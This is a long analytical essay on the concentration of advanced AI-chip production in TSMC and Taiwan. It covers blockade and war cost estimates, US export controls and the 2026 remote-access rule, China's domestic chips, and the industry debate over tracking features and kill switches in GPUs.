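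Some of these chips are also harder to buy than others. AMD sells its GPUs to anyone allowed to buy them, but customers mostly rent Trainium and TPUs through Amazon's and Google's clouds. SemiAnalysis reported that Google has started selling TPU systems to outside customers and that Anthropic wants at least a million chips. Still, a hospital or small government that wants to own its hardware has less choice than the table suggests.

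### Other foundries

Samsung is the most complete alternative to TSMC because it makes processors and HBM and can package them together. A phone chip made on its 2-nanometre process was on the market in early 2026, before any product with a 2-nanometre TSMC chip, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But being first has not brought Samsung many customers. Its share of foundry revenue fell from 12.4 per cent at the start of 2023 to 5.9 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to UDN's *中芯進逼三星搶當晶圓二哥 全球排名恐將洗牌* (2026). In its second quarter of sales, TSMC's 2-nanometre process earned roughly as much as Samsung's entire foundry business had a quarter earlier.

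Intel also reached the market with a chip of this class in early 2026, a laptop processor called Panther Lake. Intel designed it, so it is little evidence of whether other companies will trust Intel with their designs. Intel does not appear among TrendForce's ten largest foundries, although tenth place required only $432 million in quarterly revenue. Phone and laptop chips also use much smaller dies than AI chips do, and under the yield formula a process can work well for small dies and fail for large ones. Either company would be a real second source if an outside customer were shipping dies of about 800 square millimetres from it in volume.

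Terafab, Elon Musk's plan to build chip factories, could add capacity without adding an independent manufacturer. Wei confirmed in October 2026 that TSMC was discussing whether it could use Terafab's capacity. The talks had not settled who would own what, but Wei insisted that TSMC would have to run any factory involved. On those terms, customers might get chips more easily but would depend on TSMC's engineers and recipes as much as before.

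SMIC is different because it serves a chain that China is trying to make independent of everyone else. Export rules keep ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China, so SMIC has to print its finest layers with older machines in several passes. This method works, and TSMC used the older machines for its first 7-nanometre process too. But each extra pass takes time and can introduce defects, which are a particular problem for large dies. SMIC's revenue has doubled since early 2023, to $3 billion a quarter, but much of its recent growth came from chips for consumer electronics and for the supporting parts of AI servers.

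Its best-known AI customer is Huawei, which designs the Ascend chips. You et al. estimate that Huawei produced about 800,000 of them in 2025, equivalent to 530,000 H100s, with a range of 450,000 to 620,000. NVIDIA shipped more than five times as much in a single quarter. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That is still enough to be useful to a government that cannot count on buying from NVIDIA.

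Even Huawei's output in 2025 may not show what China can make alone. Until the United States tightened its controls, Huawei used imported HBM and processor dies from TSMC. The US Commerce Department put Ascend production for 2025 at only 200,000 chips, and You and colleagues suggest that this much lower figure may include only chips made entirely within China. Huawei now depends largely on CXMT, which is planning a second factory in Beijing, to replace the imported memory. CXMT has grown mainly by selling ordinary DRAM, so Huawei could end up with more working processors than it has HBM for.

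## First view: production should not depend on Taiwan

Many US officials see the chip industry's reliance on TSMC mainly as a problem of geography. The company's most advanced factories are in Taiwan, which is claimed by China, has frequent earthquakes and imports nearly all its fuel. Of the four assurances a buyer might want, these officials worry most about supply. They want enough factories elsewhere that no single event could stop most of the world's production of advanced chips.

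Both main US parties have made this case. Scott Bessent, Donald Trump's Treasury Secretary, said in January 2026 that reliance on Taiwan was the world economy's "single biggest point of single failure", and that a blockade would mean "an economic apocalypse". Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, recalled the Biden administration's message to the industry as "This is crazy. We have to do something about it." Mickle quotes both men in *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*, a New York Times investigation. Biden's CHIPS Act of 2022 offered about $50 billion in subsidies for chipmaking in the United States. Trump called the act "a horrible, horrible thing" and threatened tariffs instead, but he also wants chip factories built in the United States.

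Admiral Philip Davidson, then the US commander in the Indo-Pacific, told a Senate committee in March 2021 that the threat to Taiwan was "manifest during this decade" and could come within six years, or by 2027. Many defence planners doubt that China could move so soon, and Leonard (2026), in *The EU has a US$2 trillion Taiwan problem*, saw no sign that China's president, Xi Jinping, plans to invade any time soon. But the case for moving production doesn't require war to be likely, only that the loss would be enormous if war came.

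### Invasion, blockade and inspection

China could interrupt the supply in at least three ways. In an *invasion*, fighting could damage the fabs, cyberattacks could cut off their power and water, and engineers might refuse to work. A *blockade* could stop every fab without damaging it, by preventing chips from leaving and fuel, gases and spare parts from arriving. Under an *inspection regime*, China would claim the right to clear traffic to and from Taiwan through its own customs, and might stop only some ships and planes.

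Even cargo inspections could cause problems for AI chip shipments. A Bloomberg Economics study of February 2026, republished by Insurance Journal (2026), suggests that planes bound for Taiwan might have to declare their cargo or land in China first. If China applied the same rule to planes leaving Taiwan, some would be carrying chips that US law bars from China. Beijing could also hold up one company's shipments while letting another's through.

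The same study estimates what the more serious cases would cost. The table gives the change in GDP in the first year.

| Scenario | World | United States | China | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War between the United States and China | −9.6% | −6.6% | −11% | −40% (assumed) |
| Full blockade lasting a year | −5.3% | −3.2% | −8.9% | −12.5% |
| Higher tension, short of a crisis | −0.2% | −0.2% | −0.6% | not given |

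The economists estimate that a war would cost about $10.6 trillion. They assumed that trade between the United States and China stops completely, that US allies put 50 per cent tariffs on Chinese goods and that fighting disrupts ports across East Asia. They modelled a year-long war so that the result could be compared with their other studies, although they thought a few months more plausible. They left out nuclear weapons, attacks on either country's homeland and the loss of Chinese critical minerals. There is no separate estimate for an inspection regime, whose cost would depend on how much China let through.

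Bloomberg Economics has since lowered its estimate of the total loss. Leonard's June 2026 article puts the fall in world GDP at more than 8 per cent and Germany's at about 14 per cent, "roughly twice as much as the US or China". That implies a loss of around 7 per cent for China, rather than 11. The article does not explain the revision.

The blockade figure is better evidence for moving factories than the larger war figure. Much of the damage in a war would come from broken trade and closed shipping lanes, which new fabs in Arizona would not fix. In the blockade scenario, most of the damage comes from missing chips. The model assumes that a blockade removes 62 per cent of the world's most advanced logic chips and 31 per cent of older ones, and that factories using them cut output roughly in proportion.

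That last assumption matters a great deal because a carmaker missing one chip might be able to redesign around it, or might have to stop the whole production line. By the study's estimate, a war would cost more than 15 per cent of world GDP if every industry that uses chips stopped completely. A confidential report that the consultancy McKinsey wrote for the US chip industry in 2022 was also gloomier. According to Mickle, it found that losing Taiwan's chips would cut US output by 11 per cent and China's by 16. The Western Journal's *A China-Taiwan War Could Bring The Global Economy to Its Knees* reports an estimate by the research firm Rhodium Group that a blockade could cost chip-using industries up to $1.6 trillion in annual revenue. That figure measures revenue rather than GDP, so it can't be compared with the others. These estimates show only roughly how large the losses would be.

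For AI, the shortfall would be far worse than 62 per cent, because TSMC makes the processors for nearly all the leading chips. Data centres would keep running on their existing hardware, so the loss would be in growth. If quarterly sales of computing power kept doubling every nine months or so, the total ever sold would grow by a factor of 2^(12/9), or about 2.5, in a year. A year without new chips would therefore leave the world with roughly 40 per cent of the AI computing power it would otherwise have had, ignoring chips already in the pipeline and old ones that wear out.

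### Gas, helium and earthquakes

The 2026 war in Iran tested part of this argument. CSIS's *The Iran Conflict Illuminates Taiwan's Unique Energy Security Challenge* reports that Taiwan bought 34 per cent of its liquefied natural gas from the Middle East in 2024. Fuel from the region generated 16 per cent of Taiwan's electricity in 2025, according to Ifri, a French research institute. Chipmaking also needs helium, and Ifri says that Taiwan's chipmakers had been getting more than 80 per cent of theirs from the region. Global Taiwan Institute (2026) reported that Iranian attacks on Ras Laffan, Qatar's gas hub, cut off about 14 per cent of the world's helium supply.

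The war raised costs, but there is little sign that it stopped chip production. Taiwan's state energy companies paid heavily for cargoes that had been heading to other customers, but TSMC's third-quarter revenue showed no sign of a stoppage. Simorre (2026), in *Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz*, expects Taiwan to turn towards American gas and back to nuclear power.

This is only mildly reassuring, because Taiwan coped by finding other ships, which could not dock during a blockade. The law requires a gas reserve of only 11 days, rising to 14 next year, according to The Deep Dive's *Taiwan Chips In Limbo*. A blockade could therefore shut the fabs without anyone firing at them, unless the government cut off other users to keep them powered.

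Earthquakes are a weaker reason to avoid depending on Taiwan. TSMC has fabs in several cities along the west coast, and after a magnitude-7.2 earthquake in April 2024 it had most of its equipment running again within a day. A worse earthquake could ruin many wafers and close one cluster of fabs for months, but it probably wouldn't stop every cluster at once.

### Why buyers don't pay for insurance

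Chip buyers have mostly not paid for factories outside Taiwan on their own initiative, which is surprising if the danger is so large. In July 2023, the heads of the CIA and US national intelligence gave a classified briefing to the chief executives of Apple, NVIDIA, AMD and Qualcomm. Apple's Tim Cook later told officials that he slept "with one eye open". But people close to the industry told Mickle that the companies placed no significant new orders for US-made chips afterwards.

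Bill Wiseman of McKinsey described the executives' reasoning as "If we're screwed, everyone else is screwed". Paying extra for American chips raises a company's costs above its rivals' every quarter, but if it loses its supply along with everyone else, it can at least tell shareholders that nobody did better. If the chance of a cutoff is 2 per cent a year, each extra dollar spent annually has to save more than $50 in a cutoff to be worthwhile.

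A company that pays for a fab outside Taiwan can't count on being the only one with chips in a crisis, however profitable that would be. No single customer can easily fill a fab, so the plant has to serve its rivals too, and a buyer that waits can hope to use capacity that others paid to create. A government might also decide who gets the chips. Leonard describes an exercise in which European officials felt sure their economies could survive losing half of Taiwan's chip exports. The delegates representing Taipei and Washington then told them the United States would get everything that was left.

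Every buyer would be safer if all of them paid for production outside Taiwan, but none has much reason to go first. This collective-action problem is the best argument for subsidies or tariffs, since either can make the whole industry pay at once. But the exercise suggests that production in Arizona would help American buyers more than European ones, who would be relying on the US government instead of Taiwan's.

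### Costs, engineers and Thompson's "TSMC Risk"

One objection is that moving production is expensive and leaves much of the dependence in place. Industry executives told Mickle that US-made chips cost over 25 per cent more. That is a serious difference for a cheap chip, but it looks affordable for an AI chip. Even if the whole production cost of NVIDIA's B200 rose by a quarter, the extra $1,600 or so would be around 5 per cent of the chip's price.

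The objection that foreign fabs would still depend on Taiwan is harder to answer. Taiwan has an unofficial rule that TSMC must introduce its newest technology at home, so its foreign fabs run behind, and the engineers who develop each new process are mostly in Taiwan. If the island were cut off, a fab in Arizona could presumably keep making existing chips for some time. It would have more trouble solving unusual faults or moving to the next node, and it would still need somewhere to package its dies. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) adds that no country could bring home the whole chain, which includes German optics, Japanese chemicals and Dutch machines. New fabs abroad would therefore reduce the damage from a crisis by less than their share of world capacity suggests.

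In *TSMC Risk*, published in Stratechery in early 2026, technology analyst Ben Thompson says he thinks the industry is worrying about the wrong TSMC problem. The company's capital spending fell in both 2023 and 2024, just as ChatGPT set off a rush for AI chips. Because a new fab takes two to three years to build, that caution caused the shortage of 2026. Being cautious was rational for TSMC, since a foundry's costs hardly fall when demand does, and its chief executive, Wei, said that investing carelessly would be "a big disaster". But it shifted the risk to the cloud companies, which lose revenue whenever they can't get enough chips.

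Thompson thinks only competition will change this, so customers would have to help Samsung or Intel become real alternatives. That would also give buyers a selfish reason to do what the security officials want, because lost sales hurt them now, while a blockade may never happen. TSMC has become bolder since the article appeared, raising its planned spending for 2026 by about $8 billion. A second supplier would not necessarily make its chips in a safer place. Samsung has large fabs in South Korea, where a war over Taiwan would cut GDP by 23 per cent, according to Bloomberg Economics' February study.

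### The silicon shield

Many people in Taiwan object for a different reason. They think the world's dependence helps keep the island safe, and they call the chip industry a "silicon shield". The phrase covers two claims: that China won't attack because it needs the chips, and that the United States will defend Taiwan because it needs them too.

The first claim has some support in the estimates above, since a blockade would hurt China's economy far more than America's. Critics reply that China wanted Taiwan long before anyone made chips there. McKinney (2024) argues in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence* that the motive is irrelevant, because deterrence works by adding to the losses an attacker would face. That seems right, but it makes chips only one deterrent among many. Russia invaded Ukraine despite the damage to its own economy, as Sullivan reminded chip executives in 2022.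 Bonnie Glaser, who wrote the introduction to *If China Attacks Taiwan* (2026), by Greitens, Cooper and colleagues, also warns that Xi might accept very heavy losses if he thought Taiwan was about to separate permanently.

Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, argued the opposite of the second claim in 2025, when he asked for half of production to move to the United States. "If you have 95%, how am I gonna get it to protect you?" he said in an interview that KEYT reported. Taiwan refused. *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (Goldstein, 2026) argues that TSMC's investment in Arizona could help draw the United States into a war with a nuclear power. Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours military restraint, considers such a war far worse than losing the chips.

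Pham and Scholten worry instead that if the United States could manage without Taiwan, it would have less reason to defend the island. They also worry that export controls are leading China to learn to manage without Western suppliers. They would accept a TSMC fab in Arizona but would oppose rebuilding the entire chain in the United States.

So moving factories could make a war less damaging but also more likely. A policy that halved the damage from a war but more than doubled the chance of one would be a mistake, because it would raise the expected loss. Nobody has a good estimate of either the chance or the damage. A few fabs in Arizona seem unlikely to double the chance of war, since China's decision depends on much else, but the objection becomes more serious the closer the United States comes to self-sufficiency.

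### Could China use the factories?

Taiwan's chip factories are a weaker shield against invasion if an invader can capture them and keep them running. In May 2024, Bloomberg reported that ASML can remotely shut down the extreme ultraviolet machines it has sold to TSMC. This would be a kill switch, a mechanism that lets someone other than the owner disable a device remotely. According to the version in the Bangkok Post, ASML reassured the Dutch government about this ability, and the Netherlands ran simulations of an invasion. The sources were anonymous, and both companies declined to comment. But Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had already said publicly that an invasion would leave its factories "non-operable".

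A remote switch may be unnecessary, because the machines need such frequent servicing that they would soon stop without ASML's spare parts, according to the same sources. McKinney doubts that this is enough, because Chinese engineers might eventually find ways to keep them running. In 2021, he and Peter Harris argued that Taiwan should threaten to destroy its own machines. Disabling them remotely would be less destructive, but China could cut the fifteen undersea cables that connect Taiwan to the internet before anyone sent the command.

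If the shutdown worked, China would gain little advanced production by seizing the fabs. It might still capture useful older lines, because the reported switch covers only the extreme ultraviolet machines. It would also still have political reasons to invade, and disabled fabs could satisfy a rival that wanted only to deprive the United States of chips. Thompson argues that if the United States alone had decisive AI, China's best move might be to destroy TSMC with missiles.

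The threat to disable ASML's machines in Taiwan may help prevent an invasion, but a company waiting for GPUs would be no better off if the machines were disabled than if they were captured. Disabling them would turn an interruption into a much longer loss, because even intact fabs could not restart until ASML's engineers were willing and able to return.

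## Second view: the concentration should be used to control who gets AI chips

Some people in Washington, along with many AI governance researchers, care most about who holds the chips. They see the small number of suppliers as an opportunity, because a government with power over a few firms can decide who gets the chips. The officials who want chip factories outside Taiwan see the same concentration as a danger.

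### Why chips are easier to control than software

An AI developer needs computing power, data, algorithms and skilled people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argued that computing power is the easiest of these for a government to control. Chips are *detectable*, because a large cluster needs a big building, heavy cooling and a lot of electricity. By the paper's figures, 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts. Chips are *excludable*, because whoever has one can stop others from using it. Nobody can do that with a published algorithm, and the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Chips are also *quantifiable*, because officials can count them and look up their speed.

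This depends largely on the supply chain being so concentrated, because a government can begin with TSMC, ASML and a few others and follow the chips from there. But a government that knows where the chips are still knows little about how they are used. Sastry, Heim and their colleagues noted that a satellite picture may show a data centre without showing what runs inside, and that most large data centres hold mainly ordinary servers.

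Controlling chips also gives a government more power over training a model than over using one. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to keep the option of restraining AI development, up to a complete halt, in case they decide that it has become too dangerous. They could do this only if they knew where nearly all the chips were. Barnett expects that tracking new chips as they leave a few factories would be considerably easier than finding chips already sold, and that a wide spread of chips would be hard to reverse. This gives even a government that doesn't currently want to slow AI development a reason to control sales now.

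Most US officials have the narrower aim of staying ahead of China. The two aims can conflict, because a lasting halt would need China's cooperation, and monitoring would be harder if China had its own supply of chips.

### How US law reaches chips made in Taiwan

An ordinary export ban covers goods that leave the United States, so it would not obviously stop TSMC from sending a chip from Taiwan to Shenzhen. The *foreign direct product rule* fills this gap by extending US export law to foreign-made products that are the direct product of certain American technology or software, or that come from a plant whose essential equipment is a direct product of such technology or software.

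Almost every advanced chip meets that test, because designers use American software and fabs use American machines to deposit, etch and inspect layers. If the chip is also fast enough and going to a restricted destination or customer, the company shipping it needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. Foreign foundries comply because BIS can fine them or cut off the tools and software they need.

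BIS used the rule in October 2023 when it blacklisted 13 Chinese entities involved in developing AI chips. Foundries then needed a BIS licence to send those entities any chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. A controlled chip remains under US law even after it is built into a foreign-made board or server, according to the National Law Review (2026).

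### From October 2022 to November 2026

BIS introduced its first broad controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022 and tightened them a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The new rules stopped NVIDIA from selling China the H800, a reduced version of the H100. NVIDIA responded with the H20. The H100 is 3.3 to 6.7 times as fast as the H20, depending on the number format, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* (2025).

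In the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences almost everywhere and put countries into tiers. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) objected that the quotas would cover mainstream products regardless of their use. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

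Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips rented computing time on them from data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, which became leading importers of AI chips. The rentals appeared to be legal, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

An interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this business. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that gives companies based in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, more than a set amount of computing power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that exporters must find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns or controls them. If the data centre won't disclose this, BIS will presume the exporter knew of a prohibited use. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90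 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whatever their use, because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. Recipients with a US parent company are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports.

Foundries and packagers have to check more carefully who designed a chip. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires them to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise, for example because BIS has approved the designer. The November rule removes some ways to rebut this presumption for designers from China, several other restricted countries and the five newly added ones. It also requires a licence to ship a data-centre chip to any destination if its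 designer is neither approved nor authorised. This makes it harder for a shell company to order chips for a blacklisted one, but it also affects firms from friendly countries. Holland & Knight warns that designers based in Israel cannot qualify as authorised, so they face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

### How much is 12,000,000?

The rule sets its data-centre limit at 12,000,000 units of *total processing performance* (TPP). BIS calculates a chip's TPP by taking its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, and multiplying by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is

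1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

The number of H100s that reach the limit is therefore

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

TechCrunch put the limit at about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The H200 has the same score as the H100 because the two differ mainly in memory. NVIDIA's B200 scores roughly 36,000, so about 330 of them reach the limit, which is fewer than five of the company's 72-GPU cabinets hold. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

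The limit is still well below what a frontier training run needs, by a factor of 13 if the run takes 10,000 H100s. That margin will shrink, because the computing power needed for a given level of AI capability falls each year, by a factor of between 3 and 60 according to estimates Barnett cites. A run that needs 10,000 H100s today would need only 750 in about two years and four months at the slowest rate, or in less than eight months at the fastest. BIS would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would affect more ordinary customers.

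It is also unclear whether BIS has the legal power to regulate renting. BIS used to advise cloud companies that providing computing power was a service outside its rules, because the customer receives no chip. WilmerHale notes that BIS had asked Congress for new authority through the Remote Access Security Act, which has not become law. BIS now says some of this business has been illegal since 2023, including supplying chips to a data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half the computing power.

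Even a lawful rule must rely largely on what companies declare. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists abilities that export controls depend on but do not provide, including checking who uses a chip after its sale and detecting when it has gone through a third country. The November rule adds paperwork, which should deter careful companies, but someone willing to lie about a customer can also lie on the new forms.

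### Refusing to sell, or selling enough to keep China buying

People who agree that the United States should use its control over chips disagree about how. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House select committee on China, wants to deny chips to Chinese companies. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), he welcomed the November rule by saying, "Our most advanced AI chips are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy." The aim is to limit the total computing power available to China's military and its AI developers.

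Trump took a different approach in December 2025, when he said he would let NVIDIA sell the H200 to China, with 25 per cent going to the US government. He argued that the sales would reduce demand for Chinese chips and so keep American firms ahead, according to Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025). Under this strategy, China gets good chips but not the best, and its companies keep writing software for NVIDIA's chips instead of Huawei's.

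BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned the decision into a rule. BIS would stop refusing licences by default for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed, and would instead judge each application separately. Exporters had to certify that the exports would not make US customers wait longer for chips. For every chip of a given model sent to China, at least two had to have gone to US customers. An independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment.

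Between December 2025 and May 2026, the US government approved licences to sell 879,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips to China, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked for, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). About 31 per cent were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, all of which the Pentagon lists as linked to China's military. Each approved chip has at least the computing power of an H100, so the total is more than one and a half times Huawei's estimated 2025 output of 530,000 H100-equivalents. Moolenaar's concern about total computing power seems justified, because limiting the speed of each chip does little to restrict the total if China can buy hundreds of thousands of them.

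Few of the chips arrived, however. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that none had by May, and that a Commerce official described deliveries in July as very few. Beijing was discouraging purchases, and NVIDIA has since stopped shipping H200s to China. Trump's strategy has therefore never been properly tested. The lack of deliveries also undermines it, because customers come to depend on suppliers they expect to keep supplying them. Washington banned the H20 in 2025 and allowed it again months later, but by then Chinese officials had begun pushing companies towards domestic chips. Eric Xu of Huawei now promotes his company's products as slower than imports but guaranteed to arrive, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*.

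Moolenaar suggested a compromise in July 2025, under which the United States would let China buy only chips slightly better than those it can make in quantity. American firms could then compete in China without moving the country far ahead. But officials would need to know what China can make, and estimates of Huawei's production in 2025 differ by a factor of four. Officials would also need to cap the number of chips sold.

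### The defence bill

Congress is close to taking some of these decisions away from the president. By 3 December 2026, the leaders whose approval was needed had agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to sources who spoke to the Bloomberg reporter Eastland. One of them, the Chip Security Act, deals with checking where exported chips are. The defence bill still has to pass, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

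The *AI Overwatch Act* would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Trump already opposes such sales, so the bill would mainly stop him, or a later president, from changing course quickly. It also has provisions against remote access, which could help settle the doubt about BIS's authority. As introduced in the House, it would have given Congress 30 days to block certain licences (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*).

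The *MATCH Act* would direct the administration to negotiate with allies over tighter limits on the chipmaking machines that firms such as ASML and Tokyo Electron sell to China, then to impose its own controls on foreign companies. An earlier version banned ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China, but legislators have softened this to require US permission.

A similar effort failed in 2025. The *GAIN AI Act*, sponsored by Senator Jim Banks of Indiana, would have let American customers buy AI chips before Chinese ones could. NVIDIA led the lobbying against it, with White House support, and legislators dropped it from that year's defence bill. BIS then required a similar promise to put US customers first as a condition of H200 sales.

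### Do controls speed up China's own chips?

Critics say the controls create the competitor they are supposed to hold back. A Chinese company that can't buy from NVIDIA will buy from Huawei, and Huawei can spend the money on developing better chips. *GT Voice* (2026), in China's state-run newspaper Global Times, makes this case, citing a 123 per cent rise in SMIC's quarterly profit.

Chinese technology companies are shifting spending from NVIDIA to domestic suppliers. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.2 billion) on NVIDIA chips in 2027 and may now move up to half of its NVIDIA budget to Chinese suppliers, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*. Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar changes. Huawei's Xu says the company's Ascend chips already outsell NVIDIA's in China. Shares in Chinese chip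 suppliers have also risen, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* (2026).

But these are signs of demand, which Chinese chipmakers already had. Xu admits that Huawei cannot make enough chips even for customers at home. If a company already sells everything it can produce, extra orders raise its prices and profits long before they raise its output. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Global Times, 2026) reports that SMIC's total capacity grew by about 10 per cent in the year to September, and quotes a Chinese analyst who calls advanced lithography machines a remaining bottleneck. Analysts in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* forecast that Chinese suppliers will take nearly the whole market, but their share also rises when NVIDIA leaves,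 even if their output doesn't.

In the short run, the controls probably reduce China's computing power. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said of the latest restrictions, "It sets everyone back in China." Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, warned that without overseas data centres the time between its major models could go from six months to more than a year. The developer Z.ai is behind schedule with its next model, but that news came so soon after the November rule that the rule probably doesn't explain the whole delay. Some of the money is going unspent rather than moving to Huawei, as Mint's *China's AI race* (2026) reports that Chinese cloud companies' total AI investment is likely to slow. It also reports that TSMC has suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers, which leaves them more dependent on SMIC.

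Over a longer period, higher profits could pay for more factories, but their output would depend largely on whether China can get the machines to fill them. The MATCH Act is therefore at least as important to the denial strategy as any limit on GPUs. China was subsidising its chip industry well before 2022, so it would have built some of this capacity anyway.

The effect on software may be harder to reverse. Chinese engineers are now writing and tuning code for Huawei's Ascend chips, as others have long done for NVIDIA's. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, has worked with Ascend chips for more than a year and recently released tools to help others use them. An engineer who has moved a company's models to Ascend has much less reason to go back to NVIDIA, even if Washington allows sales again.

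## Third view: a chip should answer only to its owner

Export controls would be easier to enforce if officials could track a chip after its sale, or switch it off when it reached the wrong country. NVIDIA, much of the American chip industry and many security engineers object to building such powers into hardware. They think only the owner should be able to monitor, restrict or disable a chip. The Chinese government also wants American chips to work this way, but has publicly doubted NVIDIA's assurance that they already do.

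### NVIDIA's case

The fullest statement of this view is NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, from August 2025. A *backdoor* is a hidden way for someone other than the owner to access a device. NVIDIA says that its GPUs do not have backdoors or kill switches and never should.

NVIDIA's first argument is that a built-in control would make chips less secure, because anyone who steals the secret that operates it gets the same power as the government. NVIDIA contrasts this with "defense in depth", in which several safeguards overlap so that no single failure can bring down a system. When researchers found Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in ordinary processors, companies and governments hurried to remove the danger, and NVIDIA thinks it would be perverse to add new flaws on purpose.

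How serious the flaw would be depends on what the control can do. Someone who stole the secret behind a kill switch might stop thousands of GPUs at once, while someone who broke into a location check might learn only where the chips are. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a Washington policy group, argues that even location checks could compromise the systems that the chips power. They could, because any extra code that accepts outside messages may contain mistakes, but the risk looks much smaller than with a kill switch. NVIDIA also says in its statement that its GPUs are used in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and casino machines. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, supporters of the Chip Security Act, the main bill on location checks, say it covers only data-centre GPUs, so most of those machines would presumably be unaffected.

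The other argument is that foreign customers will avoid chips that the US government could influence. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), John Neuffer, chief executive of the Semiconductor Industry Association, warned that rushing to require unproven features could undermine global trust in American chips. He also called the proposed mechanisms "potentially infeasible". A joint letter from CCIA and other industry groups asked Congress to have technical experts evaluate the mechanisms before making any of them compulsory.

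NVIDIA, a member of Neuffer's association, seems to have been less doubtful in private. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who co-sponsors the bill, said the company's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put that in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

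The remaining argument is about trust, which is hard to measure. The trade group ITI says that allies increasingly worry about American technology and that some are replacing US software with open-source alternatives, though it calls the worries unfounded (DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*). AI chips are much harder to replace than software, and buying Huawei's instead would raise the same worries about Beijing.

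Prices also suggest that many buyers will accept some risk of foreign interference. At the end of October 2026, sellers on mainland China's unofficial market were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Buyers may be less willing to accept that risk once they have good alternatives.

### The Clipper chip

NVIDIA's main historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls. The National Security Agency designed it so that the police could still listen. Each chip had its own secret key, and two government agencies each kept half of a copy. During a call, the chip sent a short block of data that let anyone with both halves unlock the conversation. Police with legal authority could ask the agencies for the halves.

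In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the checksum protecting this block was only 16 bits long. It had just 65,536 possible values, so a user could find a fake block that the chip would accept and then make encrypted calls that the police could not unlock. NVIDIA says Clipper's flaws could have let "malicious parties" tamper with the software. But the flaw Blaze found helped users escape the government's control and did not let strangers listen in.

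A Greek case supports NVIDIA's security argument better. In 2004 and 2005, intruders secretly activated wiretapping functions in Vodafone Greece's telephone exchanges and listened to the prime minister and about 100 other people. The equipment's maker had included those functions for lawful police use.

Clipper is better evidence about trust. Few people outside government wanted a phone whose encryption keys were held by US agencies, and the project soon collapsed. But they could get other encryption software free, while buyers of leading AI chips have very little choice. Clipper also exposed what people said, whereas a location check reveals only where a machine is. A kill switch is more like Clipper, because it too would give outsiders a secret with power over every device.

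### China's complaint about the H20

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned NVIDIA to explain "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip and provide supporting documents. About two weeks earlier, NVIDIA had announced that Washington would let it sell the H20 in China again. The CAC said that serious security problems in NVIDIA's chips had come to light, that US lawmakers wanted tracking features in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were "mature".

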